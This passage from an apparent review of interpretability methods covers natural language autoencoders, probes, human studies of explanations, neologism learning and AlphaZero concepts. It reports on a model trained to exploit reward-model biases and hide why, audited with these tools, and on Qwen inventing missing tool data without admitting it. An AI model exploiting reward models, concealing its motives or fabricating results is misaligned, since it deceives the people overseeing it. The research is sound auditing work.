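Flow-NLA, their alternative, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right and the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to right and up. Without a description, the best guess lies between the two. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the guess moves towards right and the error falls. The verbalizer's reward adds up this benefit over many levels of noise, so it depends on the whole range of activations that fit a description, not only on their average.

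The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' own NLAs trained in the original way.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description | Questions about the text answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

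Flow-NLA mostly prevents the increase in confabulation that training otherwise causes, but it does not remove the confabulation that the warm start introduced, and most claims still lack support. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus but better for Gemma. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may account for some of the improvement.

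Denamganaï's argument also applies to this reward. If the descriptions swapped "rewarded" and "penalized" and the new reconstructor swapped them back before removing the noise, the reward would not change. A richer reconstruction test can favour more informative descriptions, but it still doesn't check whether they are true. Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for descriptions that distinguish true accounts from similar false ones, which would train the verbalizer for the task it failed.

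### Training the target model

Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the target model during its training. Each one predicts a chosen fact from the activation, such as whether a certain word has appeared in the text. The model minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + *w* × classifier loss,

where *w* sets the importance of the second part. This pushes the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto then discards the classifiers and tests the activations with new probes, in case the model and the original classifiers have adapted to each other.

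In the experiments with artificial texts, the new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, and the model's predictions barely worsened. The outputs of NLAs trained afterwards were correct about these facts nearly every time, and the private codes did not appear.

RECAP worked less well on Pythia 160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. For 64 chosen words, new probes ranked a text containing the word above one without it 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for ordinary training. But a new verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. This was far better than the near-zero rate without RECAP, but it shows that a verbalizer can omit or misstate information that is easy to read from the activation. The probes could help catch these mistakes, since they scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without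 RECAP.

The choice of facts needs care. With 512 words, most of them rare, the first version of the classifiers learned to output "absent" every time. This gave a low loss without making the activations any more readable. Giving rare words more weight fixed this but made the model's predictions noticeably worse.

RECAP lacks some of the appeal of NLAs, because researchers have to decide in advance what they want to know and can't apply RECAP to a model without further training. It also needs correct answers to train on. These are easy to get for the words in a text, but for whether the model believes it is being tested, people could supply only their best guess. The classifiers might then learn to predict that guess, as the human simulator does.

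## Whether translations help people predict and audit a model

A translation is useful if it lets readers do something they otherwise could not, such as predict what the model will do or find out why it misbehaves. A translation can be useful without being faithful, or the reverse. The label "wolf" for the snow feature is false, but someone who uses it to guess which photographs activate the feature will be right 90% of the time. If a verbalizer correctly writes that a model is reading an email about a late invoice, someone who has the email learns nothing new from the description.

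One measure of usefulness is simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs using an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the output from an input and an explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which the reader has also seen the output and predicts what the model would do if the input changed. The important figure is the uplift, which is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. A reader who is right 80% of the time either way gets no uplift, even if the explanation is true. The uplift can also be negative, because an explanation can mislead (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 2026).

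### People who saw a classifier's concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Some had help from a concept bottleneck model with six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for birds. Everyone classified ten items, chosen so that the model was right about eight.

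| What participants saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. Copying the model would have given 80% accuracy. The concepts seemed most valuable for emails that the model got wrong. Participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

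About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. When they were excluded, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than that of people shown only the answer. The people who changed concepts may just have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the higher accuracy, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. They suggest that concepts help most when the task is hard for people and the concepts are easy to check. People can see whether a sparrow has a striped chest, while judging time pressure in an email is partly a matter of opinion. But the two tasks differed in both difficulty and ease of checking, so it is unclear from these experiments which one mattered.

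*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that being able to correct the concepts made lay people more accurate only when the model was inaccurate. It reported signs that participants trusted the model too much, and did not conclude that the corrections themselves improved accuracy.

These studies measured how well people did a task with a model's help, not how well they understood the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding by asking 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. The explanations were highlighted regions instead of named concepts, but the study could control exactly how correct they were. One part of each curve contained either a peak, which meant class A, or a valley, which meant class B. The researchers shifted the highlighting to cover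 all or only some of this part. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback and then described the rule they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Improving the overlap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, so a more faithful explanation is not always a more useful one. Even with perfect highlighting, many people stayed near chance, and some who predicted well named the wrong rule. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so asking people whether a translation helped them is a poor substitute for testing them.

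Studies with people are slow and expensive. *ConSim* (2025) tests concept explanations by giving them to a language model that stands in for the user. It cites evidence that such tests tend to agree with human studies, but treats them only as an approximation. The largest tests of translations for language models also use AI readers.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) helps an AI agent find out what is wrong with a model. The agent investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They had first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as one for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to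 act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a search of the training data. An audit succeeded only if its report established that the target knew that its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon, so noticing that the target put chocolate in every recipe was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until it matched their judgments of 22 reports.

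Neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on the invented documents. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, agents without access to the target's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions of the response that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented the idea of reward-model bias.

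This is a large relative improvement, but at least 85% of the audits with an NLA still failed. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit to its cause. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents with the complete training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages. The NLA did help these agents.

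The choice of layer mattered too. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text about specific habits but not about reward models. An auditor who did not already know what to look for might have chosen the wrong layer.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its mentions of reward models may have come from its own knowledge of the fictional study rather than from the activation. The information is correct, so it helps the auditor either way. But this possibility makes the experiment stronger evidence that the descriptions are useful than that each one is faithful to its activation.

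### Predicting what an edit would change

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the same kinds of tool on behaviour that nobody had implanted. They built a system called CHIVE, which looks for surprising responses to mostly real user prompts and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script that contained the function

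randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is at least 0 and less than 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said it was between 2 and 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Removing the rest of the script made little difference. The names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model about what the function did.

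The researchers turned each edit into a claim for a predictor to judge, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or at most 15 (false claims). The predictor, an AI agent, read the conversation and gave the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

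The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that a predictor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
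| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help on a second target, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or more descriptions per call did not change the result for Gemma.

The predictors did use the tools. In one case from an earlier run, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The NLA's descriptions repeated this idea at every token of the explanation and never mentioned decompilers, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake even if the surrounding decompiled code were removed. In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned, because it had copied a default setting from an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers,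 and "xqc" is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting did not matter.

Overall, the descriptions made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% for edits that did not.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for a reason in the descriptions. These almost always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output stated the causal link for only 3 (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding these hints to a prediction based on the conversation improved the score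 by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information the predictor already had.

The same data can train a model to predict how edits will change its own behaviour. After this training, Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. They probably did not do this by reading their own internal states, because when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B both learned from the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did. When models were trained to explain their behaviour in prose, the explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do but misled stronger ones. The stronger models could already predict well, but they trusted confident claims that were often wrong.

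### Knowledge that a small model could not report

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a model can sometimes answer questions about a text more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of activations than from the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period when a piece of prose was written, or the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They phrased each question in 32 ways and gave the model either the text or descriptions of a few activations from it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing.

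The activations therefore helped reveal information that Qwen did not use when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, so an auditor with a stronger model may have less need for the NLA.

A second test measured how well the NLA's descriptions helped a judge work out why Qwen had given a wrong answer. The prompt contained 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen chose that wrong option, the judge read the NLA's description of the last square and estimated whether Qwen would have answered correctly without it or given the same wrong answer. Scores improved during the first 100 steps of the main stage of training, but neither more training nor changes to the NLA improved them further.

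Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probes are evidence against this as a general explanation, because they could partly detect whether a hint had changed an answer even though no description mentioned a hint. But those probes were used on different models and with a different kind of hint.

A third test used office tasks that Qwen could not complete because a tool was broken. In the cases the researchers kept, Qwen invented the missing information and did not admit it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the information as fake. Only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts were judged to suggest the same thing. The results varied too much between training runs to show which version of the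 NLA was better at revealing invented information.

### Better reconstruction and better answers

Results on every test improved in the first 100 steps. When Bazzani and Mossing continued to 500 steps, the NLA kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that researchers had added to the activations. But it got worse at identifying the period of a text and at mentioning a plausible method behind Qwen's answers to mathematics problems, even though reconstruction was still improving. A description has limited space, so details that help reconstruction may displace others that would be more useful to an auditor.

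Their improved NLA differs from the original in three ways:

- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one.
- It also receives a learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens.
- For the last 50 steps of training, Claude Opus 4.8 rewards claims that match the text or its likely continuations and penalizes claims that do not.

This version did better on most tests. The reward for factual claims made checkable statements about the text substantially more accurate, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts researchers had added to the activations.

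Using that reward throughout training worked less well, because the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. One test text announced a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. The original NLA wrongly placed the event at Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout called it an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". The reward also does not cover claims about the model's thinking, because the judge cannot check them against the text, and those are often the claims an auditor most wants to verify.

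Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce the work of reading long conversations by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn, but it made invented information easier to find as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage.

Reconstruction error is also an imperfect predictor of behaviour. Suppose the right change to an activation is (3, 1), but later layers respond only to the second number. A change of (3, 0) has a squared error of 1, compared with 10 for no change, yet it has no effect on the output. A change of (0, 1) has a squared error of 9 but produces exactly the right output.

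Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, found a similar conflict in real models. They gave models accounts of moral disputes, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. A small network then edited the activations from one prompt to make the model behave as if it had received the other. The researchers trained one version of this network to match the other prompt's activations and a second to match the model's next-token probabilities.

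The version trained on activations matched them better than the version trained on probabilities, but reproduced the behaviour less well. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it removed 20.4% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities, compared with 47.8% for the other version. For Gemma 4 E4B, it could leave a larger difference than making no edit. The experiment did not involve NLAs, but the standard NLA reward has the same weakness because it counts errors by their size and not by their effect on the model.

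### Implanted behaviour, content and causes

NLAs helped in the audit but not in the prediction experiment. Karvonen and colleagues point to the difference between implanted and natural behaviour as an explanation. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves content in the activations that does not belong in the conversation, such as reward models in a discussion of recipes, so an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, so a mention of "max" and "min" would not look unusual.

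This cannot be the whole explanation, because the descriptions also helped with Bazzani and Mossing's questions about age, period and language, which used an ordinary model and ordinary texts. For both those questions and the audit, the content of a description can provide the answer, for example through a phrase such as "known reward model biases" or a reference to Victorian prose. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing which of many things in the prompt caused the behaviour, and the descriptions hardly ever identify the cause. The test with the black squares also required identifying a cause, and it was one of the tests that stopped improving early.

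The readers also differed. Opus 4.8 could already predict the effects of edits fairly well from the conversation, which left less room for improvement, while Qwen3-8B was weak at reading the texts it was asked about. Asking the same strong reader about both content and causes, for both implanted and natural behaviour, would help distinguish these explanations. For now, the difference between content and causes is the explanation that fits the most results.

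The NLA helped researchers find the cause of a natural behaviour, the Russian replies to English questions. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the researchers had needed the NLA. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, without the causes, and asked for five hypotheses. For every behaviour, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Both models were trained before the paper appeared, so they could not have memorized the answers. The test may still have been too easy, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes. But it suggests that coming up with the right hypothesis is often easier than working out which of several is correct.

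Anyone who can run the model can try the edit directly, so the prediction experiment is useful mainly as a proxy for questions that trying an edit can't settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The result also isn't evidence against interventions such as steering a model with an edited description, because the predictor was not allowed to use them.

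## Coining words for concepts people lack

All the translations so far rely on words people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who proposed coining new ones, argue that these words are not enough:

1. People and machines have different concepts.
2. Existing words carry the concepts that people already have.
3. To understand machines, people therefore need new words for the concepts they lack.

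### Do machines have concepts that people lack?

A common example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that the program had recognized a general pattern that no person had thought of. They expect even concepts that people and models seem to share to differ on closer inspection.

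Superhuman play doesn't prove that a model has concepts people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of such play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. The researchers studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They ran positions from its games and from grandmasters' games through its network. At one late layer, the network's representations of AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 dimensions, while those of the grandmasters' positions spanned 7,857. Some directions therefore occur only in AlphaZero's play, though a direction is only a rough proxy for a concept.

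Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. The drop could also mean that those layers hold familiar concepts in a form that is harder to decode.

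One objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that adversarial examples will probably persist and that superhuman systems will widen the gap. Adversarial examples only weakly support the case for coining new words, because people can't learn to apply a word to a pattern they can't see.

### Would a long description do?

The second premise is partly a warning about bias. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a new word would remind researchers that the neuron's concept probably differs from the human one. But readers can't understand a new word until somebody teaches them what it means. If the researcher had labelled the snow feature "blick" instead of "wolf", the label would not have been false, but readers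 would not have learned from it that the feature responded to snow.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue that people need short words to communicate. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

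They require a word to be both general and specific, which rules out two extremes. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to almost everything and conveys little. They compare the overly specific word to a complete account of a network's circuits, and the overly general one to testing only the network's outputs.

People can understand a concept without a new word if a long description of it exists, so the point about short words does not show that understanding machines requires new words. A new word mainly makes the concept easier to learn and reuse. There is some evidence for this. *Categorization in infancy* cites experiments by Lupyan and colleagues in which adults learned labeled categories faster and with fewer errors, though it also cites work in which labels interfered. According to *Labels Direct Infants' Attention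 to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*, the labels helped adults even when the labels were redundant.

A short word can also work better than a long description for a language model. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained the embedding of a single new token on written definitions of "recasting", in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form. Putting all the definitions in the prompt made the model recast more strongly, but it often ignored other instructions, such as asking a follow-up question. With the new token instead, it followed the rest of the prompt better.

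### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a method for adding words to a language model's vocabulary:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary, and start it with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
2. Take ordinary questions and add "Give me a ~ answer" to each, with the new token in place of "~".
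3. Pair each question with an answer that shows the concept, written by a stronger model, and with one that shows the model's default behaviour.
4. Freeze all the model's other parameters, and adjust the new embedding until the model favours the first kind of answer.

Let *r*₊ be the change in the log probability of the wanted answer since training began, and *r*₋ the change for the default answer. The training loss is

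loss = −ln σ(β(*r*₊ − *r*₋)) − ln σ(β*r*₊), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

and β is a constant. Training could reduce the first term just by making the default answer less likely. The second term falls only if the wanted answer becomes more likely. With no change in either answer, the loss is 2 ln 2 = 1.39. With β = 0.2, *r*₊ = 10 and *r*₋ = −5, it is 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18.

Because the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word. The method also trains few numbers. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained 4,096 numbers per word for Mistral 7B, compared with 3.4 million for a common form of fine-tuning.

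Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B and measured how far each word moved the model's behaviour from its default towards that of the word's training examples. For instance, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences by default, and the examples for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. If the word brought the average down to 2, it would close (42.9 − 2) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 98% of the gap.

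### Asking the model what the word means

The training examples never define the new word, but researchers can ask the model to define it. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms and also gave it 12 open questions, such as what characterizes answers of this kind. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to condense the replies into an instruction.

A model's account of a word may be made up, so the researchers checked it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the instruction and measured how much of the same gap the replacement closed.

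| Concept | New word | Instruction | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The instructions did almost as well as the words themselves, which is surprising for a model that had seen only examples. But Gemma may not have been reporting what it had learned. The questions also asked for an answer in the new style, so Gemini could have inferred the concept from how Gemma wrote. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where the instruction recommended fillers such as "like" and "you know?".

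A high score also doesn't show that the instruction means the same as the word. For wrong answers, the stronger model had written training examples that contained factual or other errors. The instruction derived from Gemma's replies was to use random words, strings of characters and misspellings. It closed 127% of the gap because a random string is also a wrong answer, but it would give a reader the wrong idea of the training examples.

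Training an embedding may matter less for stronger models. Given ten examples in the prompt instead of a trained embedding, Gemma closed an average of 46% of the gap across five of the concepts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%.

New words also have to combine with others if they are to work like ordinary words such as "house". Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, one for short answers, one for answers containing more numbers, and one for answers that were more probable, according to Gemini, than a reference answer. The last concept is hard to describe in ordinary words, and the new word for it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. When they asked for all three at once, the combined score was 0.48 with the words and 0.39 with examples. Park and colleagues had less success combining two words they had trained separately, one for short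 answers and one for answers suited to children. The word for children's answers closed 69% of the gap by itself but only 23% when they used both words.

Most of these concepts already have names, and ordinary language works well for those that do. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the plain instruction used to generate the training data closed 95% of the gap for short answers, the same as the new word. For children's answers, the instruction closed 86% of the gap and the new word closed 69%. The experiments therefore mostly show people teaching words to a model.

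In one experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word to stand for a Gemma model's own idea of a good answer. They had the model score its answers and trained the word on the best and worst of them. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. This showed that Gemma rates refusals poorly, which the researchers could also see from the scores.

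### Synonyms that only machines share

Some synonyms worked even though people would not have chosen them. Asked for ten synonyms of the "single sentence" word, Gemma described it as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in its list. When Hewitt and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One of its tiramisu recipes was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4.

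They call such words machine-only synonyms. Another is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering and closed 25% of that gap. An odd noun in the prompt isn't enough to explain the effect of "lack", because "Give me a record answer" left the length unchanged. But "lack" may still make some sense to people, since a person could take a "lack answer" to be one that leaves things out.

Other synonyms may reflect a new word's starting embedding more than its concept. The words for flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" all started as the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique", "small" and "solitary", and "solitary" had almost no effect on how often it used "like". Repeating the training from several starting words would show which synonyms reflect the concept.

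Gemma's etymology was false, but the word it led to, "lack", changed the behaviour of two models. People can use "lack" to get short answers, but a reader who takes it in its ordinary sense will misunderstand the new word.

Park and colleagues saw their model produce made-up words. When asked about the new token for children's answers, it wrote "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers suspect this was a failed attempt to write the new token, which had appeared only in questions.

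### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people a machine's concepts without words. AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to guide a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction **v** that could explain the preference, requiring at every step *t* that

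**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻,

where **z**ₜ⁺ is the activation in the preferred continuation and **z**ₜ⁻ the activation in a worse one. Suppose the activations are (2, 5) and then (1, 6) in the preferred line, and (2, 3) and then (3, 4) in the other. The direction (0, 1) meets the condition, since 5 ≥ 3 and 6 ≥ 4, but (1, 0) fails at the second step. The method favours directions with few non-zero entries. If a plan works by keeping something low, such as a threat from the opponent, the inequality is reversed.

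To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on less than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept was useful if this student improved more than one trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
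- **Novelty.** They rebuilt each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty test compares games, so an idea that players know but rarely get to use could pass it.

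### What four grandmasters learned

The students were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They never received a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

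| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined accuracy rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but results this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper reports.

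Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because the sample is small. They note that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The paper describes no human control group. Only the AI students had a comparison with random positions, and those that trained on one concept also got better at random positions. Testing a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would show how much of the improvement was specific to the concepts.

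Other studies have had control groups, with mixed results. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), people played a game in which machines had discovered a strategy of deliberately accepting losses. Groups that could learn from the machines earned more than groups with only human players, and still did several generations of players later, when the machines' influence was only indirect. But in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people who read a language model's explanations of a machine-learned strategy performed no better than people who learned by themselves. People may learn more from watching a strategy than from reading about it, though the two tasks were very different.

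If the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study did learn the concepts, they did so from examples alone, so people can acquire a concept without a new word for it. The grandmasters would still need a word to discuss the concept efficiently with other players. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose combining new words with teaching by example. In their hypothetical example, a chess program that could converse might introduce a word such as "super_chess_37", answer questions about it and set puzzles suited to the player.

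### The same concept or a similar one

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits will not settle which. A grandmaster who learns from puzzles faces the same problem, since many ideas could fit the same few moves.

Matching AlphaZero's move is weak evidence that a player has the concept behind it, because the player could choose the move for some other reason and still get full marks. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn push weakens Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is not on h6.

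A better test would show the player the later position with and without the pawn on h6, and ask each time whether to sacrifice the queen. Only someone who understood the point of the detour should answer differently in the two cases. Researchers could also use the concept's direction to score pairs of continuations, and ask the player which one shows more of the idea. In each pair, a familiar concept, such as gaining space, should favor the other continuation. This would apply the condition that the reader's and the model's scores must rise together.

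Researchers can't check the player's explanation against a correct one, because no correct explanation exists. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but they warn that their description may miss much of it. They also admit that it isn't obvious what the concept's puzzles have in common. A direction that meets all the inequalities might combine several ideas. Kim and colleagues point out that teaching through conversation would be even harder to evaluate, because each learner's replies change the lesson.

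Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as a request for answers that are good by the machine's standards but short. That may be enough for a chess player, who benefits from an idea that wins games even if it isn't quite AlphaZero's, but not for an auditor if the model's concept and the auditor's differ in exactly the cases where the model misbehaves.
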